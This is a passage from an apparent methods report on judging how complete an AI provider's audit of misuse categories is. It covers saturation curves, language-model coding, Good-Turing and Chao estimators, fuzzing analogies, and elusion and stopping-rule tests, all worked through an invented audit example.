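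A few dozen conversations may be too few for a provider's audit, which differs from the reviewed studies. Most of those studies asked a narrow question of similar people, and 14 of the 16 that used interviews or focus groups were about health. Interviewers ask everyone much the same questions, so a theme that matters to the group comes up repeatedly. Twelve interviews have a 95% chance of including any theme that at least 22% of participants would raise. In the example audit, fake references make up 0.3% of the flagged conversations, so the provider would need to read about 1,000 flagged conversations for the same chance of finding one.

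In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated many hypothetical populations and found that the required sample size depended more on the average probability of observing a code, or category, than on the number of codes. Many categories in mixed traffic are rare, which raises the required sample size. The studies that Hennink and Kaiser list as exceptions are consistent with this finding. One needed 20 to 40 interviews to find themes that ran across four countries.

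Some methodologists would stop looking for a standard number. Sim, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, argue that every common way of fixing a sample size in advance, including guidelines drawn from earlier studies, rests on questionable assumptions. A methodology guide, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, describes an alternative, information power, under which a study needs more data if its aim is broad and its sample is unspecific. A search for any kind of misuse in a month of consumer traffic is close to the extreme in both breadth and lack of specificity.

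### What happens when a language model does the coding

Studies of language models have found some curves that keep rising and others that flatten almost immediately. We can't infer much about the data from either result without knowing the model's instructions.

De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, tested whether the codes a model assigns to interviews start to repeat, as human coders' do. GPT-3.5 read each interview separately and listed its 15 most relevant themes as codes. A second prompt asked whether each code conveyed the same idea as any already on a cumulative list, and those with no match joined the list. Ten interviews with data-science teachers produced 135 codes, 53 of them distinct, and 39 interviews with software engineers produced 534 codes, 66 of them distinct. In both sets, the number of distinct codes grew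 roughly in a straight line, with no clear levelling off.

The request for 15 themes probably explains part of this, since a model that must fill a quota will include marginal themes. De Paoli and Mathis offer a further explanation. If the interviews could support $S$ different codes, all equally likely, and the list already has 66, then the chance that the next interview's 15 codes include at least one new one is

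$$P(\text{at least one new}) = 1-\left(\frac{66}{S}\right)^{15}.$$

The chance is 99% with $S=90$ and still 59% with $S=70$, when only four codes remain. Real codes are far from equally likely, and the remaining ones tend to be rare, so the actual chances would be lower. The formula still shows why a reader who reports many codes per item can keep finding new ones for a long time.

De Paoli and Mathis suggest measuring saturation as the ratio of distinct codes to all codes, which was 0.39 for the teachers and 0.12 for the engineers. This ratio is a poor test of completeness. It starts at 1, falls as soon as a code repeats, and levels off if new codes keep arriving at a steady rate, so a level ratio doesn't show that new codes have run out. The example audit would score 0.02 simply because its 2,000 conversations share 40 labels.

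In other studies, the model stopped finding new codes early. Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, had GPT-4o and a human expert separately code 99 interviews with healthcare workers who had tried a virtual-reality simulation of stressful decisions. The standard model found no new codes after 15 to 20 participants, and a version that could look up guidance on thematic analysis found none after 10 to 15. The expert's most common codes also settled within 20 to 30 participants, but others, such as those on how realistic the simulation felt, needed all 99 interviews. The interviews ran out at that point, so even the expert's list may have been incomplete.

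The model's list had only 22 detailed codes to the expert's 65, and a list of fewer, broader codes stops growing sooner. The model also missed relevant passages. Human coders marked 428 of them in a subset of 20 interviews, and 190 (44%) were missed by both versions of the model. A team relying on the model's curve would have stopped after about a fifth of the interviews, with no sign that a person was still finding new things in the rest.

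Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, report an even flatter curve. They wanted to list the therapeutic techniques used by Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developer employs or has employed three of the five researchers. A model extracted 37,453 short descriptions of techniques from 606 conversations. It wrote a first list of 13 categories, then revised the list in 15 rounds with 200 descriptions each. The list still had 13 categories at the end, and the rating of how well they fitted rose only from 92 to 94. A final review merged two categories, leaving 12.

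That is reassuring if the goal is to describe what the chatbot mostly does, but it is weak evidence that no technique is missing. Sixteen batches of 200 cover at most 3,200 descriptions, less than 9% of the total. Hull and colleagues had divided the descriptions into 70 clusters and drew each batch evenly from all of them, so every batch resembled the last. They drew about 46 descriptions from each cluster in total, so a technique that made up 1% of its cluster had only about a 37% chance of appearing. They also left the residual code, "none of the above", out of the later analysis because they could not test it.

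### How a curve can flatten too soon

False saturation occurs when the number of categories found levels off because of the discovery procedure rather than because few new categories remain. It has several possible causes, and the provider can test for most of them with little effort.

The order of the data can affect when discovery seems complete. If 300 messages from one spam campaign sit next to each other, a whole batch may add no new categories, and the provider may stop just before one appears. Hennink and Kaiser list a study that reached saturation after five interviews in their original order but after eight in random order. In *Big Meaning*, Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025) had three people code Malaysian news articles about refugees, and found that the shape of a single saturation curve often reflected the order of the articles more than any long-term trend. Averaging over many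 random orders removed the kinks and showed that the coders were far from running out of codes.

The average curve can be calculated without any simulation. If category $i$ has $n_i$ of the $n$ items, the expected number of categories in a random selection of $m$ items is

$$S(m)=\sum_i\left[1-\binom{n-n_i}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}\right].$$

In the example audit, each singleton (a category found once) has a 1 in 10 chance of being in the last batch, and each doubleton (a category found twice) has about a 1 in 100 chance of having both its occurrences there. The last batch would therefore add about 0.84 new categories on average, close to the one it did add. Singletons account for nearly all of that average, which is also why Good-Turing and Chao estimates of what remains unseen rely on them.

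Shuffling also shows how much a stopping rule's result depends on chance. The audit meets its 5% threshold when the last two batches contain at most one new category. With the same 2,000 conversations and 40 categories, that would happen in a little over 40% of random orders. The provider can report the share of orders that meet the threshold instead of the result for a single order.

Shuffling hides change over time. If three new kinds of fraud appeared in the last week of the month, shuffling would spread them across all ten batches, while a chronological curve would turn upwards at the end. The provider therefore needs both curves. Rearranging finished labels also can't remove the effect of order on the coder, whose reading of each item is influenced by earlier ones. Testing for that effect requires coding the items again in a different order.

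The same settings can give a different result with smaller batches. With batches of 100, a base of four batches is only 400 flagged conversations, which contain 21 categories, and a run of two batches is 200 conversations. The eighth group of 200 added one category, or 4.8% of the 21 in the base, so the audit would have met its 5% threshold by the 1,600th conversation at the latest. A provider should therefore state the base and the run in items as well as in batches.

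A model that reads each batch in a single prompt is also more likely to miss a lone odd case when the batch is large. To check for this, the provider can sort some of the data again with 20 items in each prompt. If this produces categories that the larger batches missed, the curve was flat at least partly because of the batch size. Smaller batches cost more to run. They also produce more near-duplicates, so every extra category must pass the written rule for what counts as new.

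Showing a model the current codebook and asking whether a case fits favors existing labels, and the effect gets stronger as the codebook grows. Suppose the model compares each case with every existing label and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting any one of them. It would then misfile the first case of a new category about 25% of the time with 14 labels in the codebook, and about 55% of the time with 39. The discovery of new categories would therefore slow even if new kinds of misuse kept arriving at a constant rate.

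De Paoli and Mathis checked their list of 66 codes for duplicates and found no two with identical meanings. That check can find codes the model should have merged, but not codes it discarded by mistake, which are the ones that matter here. A better test would be for the provider to have the model sort the last five batches of the example audit again, starting from an empty codebook, and compare the result with the original 40 categories. Fresh runs will differ somewhat by chance, so the provider should do several and read the conversations behind any category that the original run lacked.

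Researchers sometimes leave out rare codes and plot only those that occur several times, reasonably treating these as the important ones. Flanders and colleagues show that this can create a plateau by itself. If a code must occur in at least three articles, its first appearance can't be in either of the last two, so the curve has to be flat at the end. They also tried a common rule that requires at least 13 documents and stops after three in a row without a new code. Coders met the rule with nine frequent codes in randomly chosen articles, but with 22 in articles that a model had picked for their variety, so the plateau in the random sample did not mean that there were no more codes to find.

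When each code was counted only at its third appearance, the artificial plateau disappeared and the curves showed no saturation. The articles still met the rule, more than once in the selected set, and many new codes appeared after each time. The example audit has the same weakness. If the provider deleted its 12 singletons and doubletons before drawing the curve, the last two batches would almost certainly add nothing.

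The discovery curve can level off because the pipeline fails to recognise unfamiliar kinds of misuse. Suppose the traffic contains 60 kinds and the pipeline can recognise only 40. The curve will level off at 40, and more data will make it look even flatter. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), an automated audit of research literature, warns that lower recall for novel entries can make a field look mature, although the share of novel entries in its own data rose in later periods. Shuffling the data, changing the batch size or emptying the codebook doesn't help, because every rerun misses the same categories. The provider needs evidence from outside the pipeline, such as a person's reading of the traffic left uncategorised or a test with categories it knows are present.

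### Whether categories can run out at all

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who object to agreement checks between coders, also argued in 2021 that saturation is not always a meaningful test of a thematic analysis, as cited by De Paoli and Mathis. Such doubts rest on the idea that a code comes from a particular reader's interpretation of the text, so another reader, or the same one a year later, may see something else. On this view, there is no fixed set of codes to exhaust, and a flat curve shows only that one reader has stopped creating new ones.

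GPT-4o and the human expert produced different curves from the same interviews, so the curves depended on the reader as well as the data. Flanders and colleagues, who accept that codes come from readers, found that whether new categories stopped appearing also depended on the level of detail. Their coders kept adding narrow codes, while the number of broad themes levelled off. Guest and colleagues argue that a ratio cancels out such differences because a finer codebook raises both the numerator and the denominator. That holds only if both rise in proportion, and splitting categories often adds more rare categories, which turn up late, than common ones.

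A provider can answer the objection by making a narrower claim, that under a fixed codebook with written rules, further conversations from the same population rarely require another category. This doesn't rule out that someone could see something new in the conversations, but other people can test it. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes earlier advice that researchers should publish the cumulative curve behind any claim of saturation. For an automated search, the provider should also publish the codebook, the prompts and the name of the model that did the coding, since coding the same 2,000 conversations with a different model could produce a different curve.

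## Estimating how many categories remain unseen

A discovery curve shows how quickly a search has been finding categories, but not how many are left to find. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Their methods need only a few numbers from a finished sample. In the invented example audit, these are 2,000 flagged conversations, 40 categories, eight singletons (categories seen once) and four doubletons (categories seen twice).

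The 28 larger categories hardly affect the calculation. They average about 71 conversations each, and a sample of this size would almost never miss a category that common, so finding one gives no information about what is missing. A category that averages one case per sample, however, has a 37% chance of not appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and an 18% chance of appearing twice. For every such category that appears once, there is probably another that the sample missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies these methods to software testing and hypothesizes that almost all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare species already discovered.

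### The Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next item belongs to a category not yet seen. I. J. Good published the standard method for estimating it in 1953, reporting on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, *Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

Let $p_i$ be the share of flagged conversations that belong to category $i$. The category is absent from a sample of $n$ items with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, and if it is absent, it adds $p_i$ to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore

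$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

The same category is a singleton with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of singletons, $\mathbb{E}[f_1]$, and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so the number of singletons divided by $n$ estimates the missing mass of a sample one item smaller. The difference is negligible when $n$ is 2,000.

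We can also see this without algebra by picking one of the 2,000 conversations at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its category is absent from the other 1,999 only if it is one of the eight singletons, so the chance is 8 in 2,000.

The audit's estimated missing mass is 0.4% of flagged conversations, or 1 in 37,500 of all conversations. If the month's traffic was 30 million conversations, about 800 of them belong to categories that are not on the list. At that rate, the next 200 flagged conversations should add 0.8 new categories, close to the average of 0.84 that the last batch added across random orderings. The estimate covers only misuse that the model flags and that coders can tell apart from existing categories.

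### How wrong the estimate could be

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the share of facts that appear once in training data to estimate how often a model will make facts up. They quote a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds whatever the sizes of the categories. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the true missing mass $M$ satisfies

$$\left|M-\frac{f_1}{n}\right|\le\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

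For 2,000 items and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 11.4 percentage points. The audit's missing mass could therefore be anywhere from zero to 11.8% of flagged conversations, and that upper limit is about 1 in 1,300 of all conversations. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either side would take about 257,000 flagged conversations.

The guarantee is so wide because it has to cover the worst possible set of categories. A narrower interval uses the counts in the sample. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, describes earlier work that expresses the variance of the error through the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons. In the simplest version, where each category's count is an independent Poisson variable, the standard error is

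$$\frac{\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}}{n}=\frac{\sqrt{8+8}}{2{,}000}=0.2\%.$$

Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range from zero to 0.8% of flagged conversations, or at most about 1 in 19,000 of all conversations. This interval is valid only if the observed counts of eight and four are close to their expected values and the errors are roughly normal, and both conditions are doubtful with so few rare categories. Both intervals also assume that conversations are drawn independently, that the mix of traffic stays fixed, and that no conversation is misfiled.

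### A lower bound on the number of categories

The missing mass is a share of conversations. To get a number of categories, the statistician Anne Chao compared singletons with doubletons. Let $f_0$ be the number of categories that exist but did not appear. Its expected value is $\sum_i(1-p_i)^n$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality links it to the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1]^2\le\mathbb{E}[f_0]\cdot\frac{2n}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}[f_2].$$

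Rearranging this and putting in the observed counts gives the Chao1 estimate of the total, where $S$ is the number of categories found:

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao1}}=S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The factor $(n-1)/n$ is almost 1, so the audit's estimate is $40+64/8=48$ categories. A bias-corrected form replaces the last fraction with $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$. It gives 45.6 and is still defined when there are no doubletons.

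The two sides of the inequality are equal only when all the categories are equally common. In practice, the very common ones add almost nothing to the sums, so the two sides are nearly equal if the rare ones are about equally common. In that case, Chao1 estimates the actual number, and its estimate agrees with the missing mass, since eight unseen categories that average one case per 2,000 make up 0.4% of flagged conversations. If some rare categories are much rarer than others, the true number is higher than the estimate, possibly much higher.

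The estimate is also sensitive to chance. Chao1 would have given 44.9 if one of the eight singletons had turned up a second time, and 50.7 if one of the four doubletons had turned up a third time. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from about 42 to 78. This interval is for the lower bound, so there could be more than 78 categories.

### Conversations that fit several categories

The example audit puts every conversation in exactly one category, but a real conversation can involve both a fake reference and identity fraud. Chao2 handles this by counting the items in which each category appears. Let $Q_1$ be the number of categories that appear in exactly one item and $Q_2$ the number that appear in exactly two. Then

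$$\hat S_{\text{Chao2}}=S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}.$$

With one category per conversation, this is the same as Chao1. With several, the missing mass can be measured in more than one way. If five of the eight singletons came from one rambling conversation and the other three from separate ones, only four conversations would contain a singleton. The chance that the next conversation contains anything new would be about 4 in 2,000, but the expected number of new categories in it would still be 8 in 2,000. Böhme instead divides $Q_1$ by the total number of labels, which estimates the share of labels that will be new. A provider should say which of these three quantities it is reporting.

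Chao2 can also count accounts instead of conversations. Suppose two of the audit's four doubletons each came from one person asking twice. Counted by account, ten categories would be seen once and two seen twice, and the estimate would rise from 48 to $40+100/4=65$. The repeats don't distort a claim about this month's conversations, since a random draw of conversations includes them in proportion to how often they occur. The higher figure is more relevant to a claim about how many kinds of misuse people attempt. It is still rough, because the formula treats all accounts alike, while a random draw of conversations is more likely to include the busiest accounts.

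### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A provider deciding whether to read more wants to know how many new categories it would find. Böhme describes a formula that starts from $\hat f_0$, the estimated number of unseen categories. When $n$ is large, the number of new categories expected in $m$ further items is approximately

$$\hat f_0\left(1-e^{-mf_1/(n\hat f_0)}\right).$$

If there are $\hat f_0=8$ unseen categories, as Chao1 estimates, another 2,000 flagged conversations should add about five. A related formula shows that the provider would need about 2,400 more flagged conversations to find 95% of the estimated 48 categories, which means sampling some 360,000 more conversations. Because 48 is a lower bound, the number needed could be much higher.

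Ecologists usually forecast no further than a doubling of the sample. An older formula, which Good and Toulmin published in 1956, shows why. For a further sample $t$ times as large as the first, the expected number of new categories is

$$tf_1-t^2f_2+t^3f_3-\cdots$$

When $t=1$, each rare category changes the forecast by 1. When $t=3$, the audit's forecast starts $24-36+27f_3$, so adding or removing one category seen three times changes it by 27. Böhme reports that Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu showed in 2016 how to extend forecasts to a total sample about $\log n$ times the original, and proved that no method can extend the range further. For 2,000 items, $\log n$ is 7.6, which would put the limit at roughly 15,000 flagged conversations. This result describes how the possible range grows with the sample, so it does not make a forecast from eight categories seen only once precise.

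### When singletons disappear or multiply

All these estimates depend on a handful of conversations, and the pipeline and the coders determine which ones. If the provider sets a minimum cluster size of two, to protect privacy or shorten the list, this removes the eight singletons and makes $f_1$ zero. The estimated missing mass is then zero, regardless of what the search has missed. Chao1 gives 32, the number of categories left on the list, which implies that none are missing even though the provider has removed eight.

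Mistaken singletons raise the estimate. If six of the eight singletons turn out to be large categories under unusual names, the audit found only 34 categories, two of them singletons, and Chao1 falls from 48 to 34.5. Coders can also lower the estimate by missing real singletons. If they had filed four new kinds of misuse under large existing categories, the correct counts would be 44 categories and 12 singletons, and Chao1 would be 62. Those four mistakes affect only 0.2% of the flagged conversations, so a pipeline with an excellent accuracy score could easily make them.

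| Version of the audit | Categories | Singletons | Missing mass (of flagged) | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first coded | 40 | 8 | 0.4% | 48 |
| Minimum size deletes the singletons | 32 | 0 | 0% | 32 |
| Six singletons are renamings | 34 | 2 | 0.1% | 34.5 |
| Second coder moves three singletons | 37 | 5 | 0.25% | 40.1 |
| Fake references get their own category | 41 | 8 | 0.4% | 49 |
| Four misfiled singletons restored | 44 | 12 | 0.6% | 62 |

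All six versions have four doubletons. The fourth and fifth versions are the two ends of the range that the audit's coders could not settle. A provider in that position should report a range of 40 to 49 instead of a single estimate.

False categories also become a larger problem as a search goes on. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and train on the ones that pass. It shows that as the easy discoveries run out, even a small rate of false acceptances can let in errors faster than real discoveries. In the audit, about 0.4% of further flagged conversations should contain something new. A coder who wrongly labels 0.4% of the others as new would add roughly one false category for every real one, and nearly all the false ones would be singletons.

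Ecologists have similar trouble. Böhme cites a study in which experts judged whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee and were right only 60% of the time. Several people should therefore read the audit's 16 singleton and doubleton conversations before anyone calculates an estimate. Misfiled singletons are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 1,984 conversations.

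### Software testing as species discovery

The closest well-tested use of these methods is in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds millions of random inputs to software to try to make it crash. Böhme treats each input as an animal and each path through the software's code as a species. Paths have a major advantage over misuse categories because the computer gives each path an exact identifier, so renaming is not a problem.

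Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on an image library for a week. After 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had last found one 31 seconds earlier, although discovery had slowed to about a tenth of its earlier rate. The wait since the last discovery could change by a factor of 10,000 in seconds, so it was useless as a guide. The Good-Turing estimate fell smoothly over the same period, from 7 in a million to 0.8 in a million.

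Chao1 was less accurate on the same run. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 singletons and 70 doubletons, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. By 24 hours there were only 95 singletons and 42 doubletons, and the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and had almost stopped finding more. The 12-hour estimate was probably about 1,000 too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low, even with tens of millions of inputs.

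In a larger experiment, Böhme ran the fuzzer ten times for 100 hours on each of six programs. The estimated totals came within 10% of their final values in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. But the final values were themselves estimates made at 100 hours, so this is better evidence that the estimates stabilize than that they are accurate. For one program, an XML parser, the figures at six hours imply a total of about 8,900 paths, but when Böhme ran that experiment for 800 hours, the fuzzer found 10,846 on average. For an encryption library, estimated completeness stayed around 90% from the sixth hour to the hundredth, while the number of paths found rose by more than a third.

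### Searches that follow their own finds

Some of these errors arose because the formulas require each category's chance of appearing to stay fixed, but AFL changes those chances as it runs. When an input reaches a new path, AFL keeps it and makes variations on it, so neighbouring paths become easier to find. Some programs also examine a file only if it starts with a particular code, and the fuzzer can't reach the paths that depend on that code until it produces it. The number of paths found can therefore seem to level off for hours and then jump. In one test, Böhme forecast that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the image library's statements after 15 minutes, and the true figure was 83.3%.

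*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) analysed this adaptive bias and introduced two kinds of estimator to deal with it. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme) later corrected an error in the other direction, using a new estimator whose median error was one-fifth that of Good-Turing. A tester who waited for the Good-Turing estimate to fall below a set risk would waste seven times more time than one who used the new estimator.

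An audit becomes adaptive when someone searches for more cases of what it has already found. Suppose the provider searches for a second case of each of the eight singletons, finds them all, and adds them to the sample. With no singletons left, the estimated missing mass is zero and Chao1 is 40, though the provider has learned nothing about any other category. Choosing conversations for their variety causes the opposite error. If the provider picks every conversation to be unlike the rest, nearly all are singletons, and the estimated missing mass stays near 100% however long the search lasts. The provider can keep cases from either kind of search in the codebook, but it should calculate the estimates from the random sample alone.

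Avestimehr and colleagues point out that when a system's output changes from one round to the next, Good-Turing applied to one batch measures how repetitive that batch is, not how much the whole search has yet to find. If a model writes 100 different examples of misuse, the estimated missing mass for the batch could be 100%, even if every example falls in a category already on the list. If it writes the same example 100 times, the estimate is zero, however many categories remain unseen.

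Ordinary traffic changes too. Reading order does not affect the estimates once the whole sample has been read, but it does if the provider stops partway. If the provider reads only the first two weeks of traffic, the estimate does not cover kinds of fraud that first appear later, because none of them are among the singletons. The provider can check for this by forecasting the second half of the sample from the first and comparing the forecast with what the coders found. Böhme suggests this kind of running comparison for fuzzers. A forecast that is too low suggests that the proportions are changing or that the search has become adaptive.

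### Recent uses in machine learning

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the missing mass to cover situations that a model has met too seldom to handle reliably. For a threshold $\tau$, they add up the probability of every state with fewer than $\tau$ examples:

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}.$$

Here $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of state $x$, and $B_n(1)$ is the ordinary missing mass. With a threshold of five, they estimated that the blind spot held about 95% of the probability, both for movement data from wearable sensors and for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. The figures depend heavily on how finely the states are defined. Splitting 14 physical activities into 78 states, by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, raised the blind-spot mass for the same recordings. With only 275 admissions and fairly specific diagnosis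 codes, few states could have reached five examples.

Pal and colleagues present this as a Good-Turing method, but they calculated their results from raw shares, $N_n(x)/n$, which give every unseen state a probability of zero. The difference matters for rare categories. In the example audit, raw shares would put 0.4% of flagged conversations in categories seen fewer than twice, all of it in categories seen exactly once. Good-Turing also estimates 0.4% for categories seen exactly once ($2f_2/n$), but adds another 0.4% for unseen categories.

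Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use Chao1 to judge how much better a prompt could get. Their "species" are short pieces of instruction that measurably change a model's behaviour. They collect these from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from prompts optimised by another program, then estimate how many remain unfound. The main formula in their paper, $f_1^2/2f_2$, leaves out the pieces already seen and would give 8 for the example audit instead of 48. A footnote gives the bias-corrected form, which they say they use in practice. They acknowledge that each source supplies its suggestions in one batch, so the draws are not fully independent, and that the estimate covers only what these sources might still produce. An audit's estimate likewise covers only what its own pipeline might still produce.

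Estimators based on similarity could reduce the dependence on category names. Yi studies the probability that a new item will closely resemble some value seen exactly $k$ times. The estimator removes each item in turn and checks whether it is close to a value that appears exactly $k$ times among the remaining items. Yi proves that even when these regions of similarity overlap, the worst-case error is no larger in order of magnitude than in the classical case. The bounds are still loose. For values seen once in a sample of 2,000 items, they allow a typical error of about 11 percentage points.

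Yi's result concerns resemblance to things already seen, but a discovery search needs the probability that a new item resembles nothing in the sample. Yi notes that Maurer studied this probability in 2022. In the audit, the provider could estimate it as the share of conversations whose descriptions have no close neighbour. No coder would have to decide what counts as a category, but someone would have to choose how similar two descriptions must be to count as close. Faults in the descriptions and vectors would also affect the estimate, so a fake reference whose vector lies near those of ordinary references would not count as new.

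### What a small missing mass can contain

A missing mass of 0.4% puts almost no limit on the number of missing categories. Eight categories that each make up 1 in 2,000 flagged conversations together have that mass, and so do 800 that each make up 1 in 200,000. In a sample of 2,000 conversations, the 800 would produce about eight singletons and almost certainly no doubletons. The bias-corrected Chao1 would estimate that 28 categories were missing, when the real number was about 790.

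The missing mass also doesn't account for harm. Pal and colleagues define a version that multiplies each state's probability by a weight for its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to an unseen category. Spangher and colleagues estimate the value of pieces they have not found by extending a curve fitted to the pieces they have. They assume that a piece's value is related to how easily it is found, and in their tests the curve predicted well up to eight pieces ahead. We have no reason to expect such a pattern in misuse, because a request for help with a mass-casualty weapon can be far rarer and far more harmful than any kind of spam.

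A catastrophic kind of misuse that occurs once in 10 million conversations would make up less than half a percent of the audit's missing mass. Reading another 300,000 conversations should cut the missing mass from 0.4% to about 0.15% of flagged conversations, but would very probably find no cases of the catastrophic kind.

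## Searching the leftovers and looking for rare categories on purpose

In the invented example audit, the estimates of unseen categories are based only on the 2,000 flagged conversations and do not cover the other 298,000. The provider can read a random sample of these leftovers to get an upper bound on how much misuse the filter could have missed. It can also search where unfamiliar categories seem most likely to be, which usually finds more for the same reading time but does not give an upper bound.

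### A random check of the leftovers

Lawyers have a similar problem when a lawsuit involves more documents than anyone can read. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, reviewers read from the top, and at some point they stop. To check whether they stopped too early, they can read a random sample of the unread documents, which lawyers call an elusion test. Elusion is the share of unread documents that are relevant, which Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, write as

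$$\text{elusion}=\frac{FN}{FN+TN}.$$

Here $FN$ is the number of relevant documents the review missed, and $TN$ is the number of irrelevant ones it correctly left out.

Suppose the audit's reviewers read 3,000 leftovers at random and find no misuse. By the rule of three, elusion is probably below 0.1%, but 0.1% of the 298,000 leftovers is about 300 conversations. The audit found 2,000 cases, so it may have caught only 87% of the misuse in its sample. Its category recall could be much lower. If the 300 missed cases were spread evenly across 50 unknown categories, with six in each, the audit would have found 40 of 90 categories, or 44%.

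The check is also unlikely to find any particular missing category. A category with 50 cases among the leftovers has about a 40% chance of appearing in the 3,000, and one with six cases has about a 6% chance. To have a 95% chance of finding a category, reviewers would need to read about 17,000 leftovers if it has 50 cases and about 117,000 if it has six. Reading 117,000 at two minutes each would take 3,900 hours.

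These figures assume that reviewers recognise all the misuse they read. If they recognise only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The provider should ask reviewers whether a conversation shows misuse of any kind, not whether it fits one of the 40 categories. If a language model reviews the conversations, it should not be the same model with the same prompt that did the filtering, because that combination would probably miss the same things.

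A real check may well find missed cases. Two in 3,000 would suggest about 200 in all, with a 95% interval from about 24 to 720. Reviewers should then compare both cases with the codebook. If both belong to known categories, the filter needs improving. If either belongs to no category, the search has missed a kind of misuse, and the provider has a reason to look for more.

Many legal teams repeat the test until they pass it. Under a rule called "accept on zero", they stop if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise they use the sample to retrain the software, continue the review and test again later. Lewis and colleagues explain that this makes a team more likely to stop when a sample happens to understate how many relevant documents remain. Suppose that 0.1% of the leftovers are misuse and retraining does not help. Each check of 3,000 leftovers has a 5% chance of finding no misuse,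 so a provider willing to run ten checks has about a 40% chance of passing one. A provider should therefore fix the size and number of checks in advance and report all of them.

### Stopping rules from document screening

Medical researchers also screen thousands of papers to find the few that belong in a review, and they have tested rules for stopping early. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, set a target for recall, the share of relevant papers found, and test whether the remaining papers could contain enough relevant ones to miss it. The example audit can use their test as follows:

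1. Choose a target, such as 95% of all misuse in the sample.
2. Work out how many missed cases would put recall below the target. With 2,000 cases found, 106 missed cases would do so.
3. Read $n$ of the $N$ leftovers at random and count the cases, $k$.
4. Calculate the chance of finding $k$ or fewer if the leftovers contained $K$ cases, where $K$ is the number from step 2:

$$p=P(X\le k),\qquad X\sim\text{Hypergeometric}(N,K,n).$$

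5. Stop if $p$ is below 5%. Otherwise keep reading, and add any new cases to the number found.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probabilities when an audit reads each conversation at most once. If the audit reads 3,000 leftover conversations and finds no misuse, $p$ is 34%, which is too high to claim 95% recall. To make that claim, it would have to read about 8,300 in total if it found no misuse, or about 13,000 if it found one case.

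Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the rule on 21 collections of papers that people had already screened in full. It missed the 95% target in 3.3% of runs and saved an average of 15% of the reading. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41% of the reading but missed the target in 39% of runs. Ending a discovery search after a run of items with no new category is similar to this second rule.

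Another common rule is to estimate the total from a small random sample and stop when reviewers have found that many. In an example from *When to stop reviewing* (2026), reviewers find five relevant papers in a sample of 100 and conclude that a collection of 10,000 contains about 500. The paper warns that such an estimate is imprecise, and a 95% interval would run from about 160 to 1,130. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen found that a rule of this kind missed the target in about 40% of runs and most often saved no work.

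When relevant items are rare, showing that a search has found most of them takes much more checking. One of the collections had 5,999 papers, only 47 of them relevant. Once reviewers had found 45 with the software's help, they had reached 95% recall but could not know it. They still had to rule out the possibility that three or more relevant papers were among the remaining 5,029. To do that with a random sample, they would have to check about 3,200 of those papers and find none that were relevant. Similarly, a search may find a rare kind of misuse quickly but be unable to show that little of it remains.

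Lewis and colleagues avoid repeated testing by drawing their random sample first. Reviewers label a random sample until it contains $r$ relevant documents, then a separate team runs the main search. The search can stop when it has independently found $j$ of those $r$ documents. If it had found only a share $t$ of all relevant documents, the number found in the sample, $X$, would follow a binomial distribution, so $j$ is the smallest number that satisfies

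$$P(X\ge j)\le 0.05,\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(r,t).$$

For 95% confidence of at least 80% recall, the search must find all 14 documents in a sample of 14 relevant ones, 28 in a sample of 30, or 135 in a sample of 158. A sample of 14 takes little work to label, but a single labelling mistake can keep the search going almost indefinitely. In one test, the longest of 100 runs took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30.

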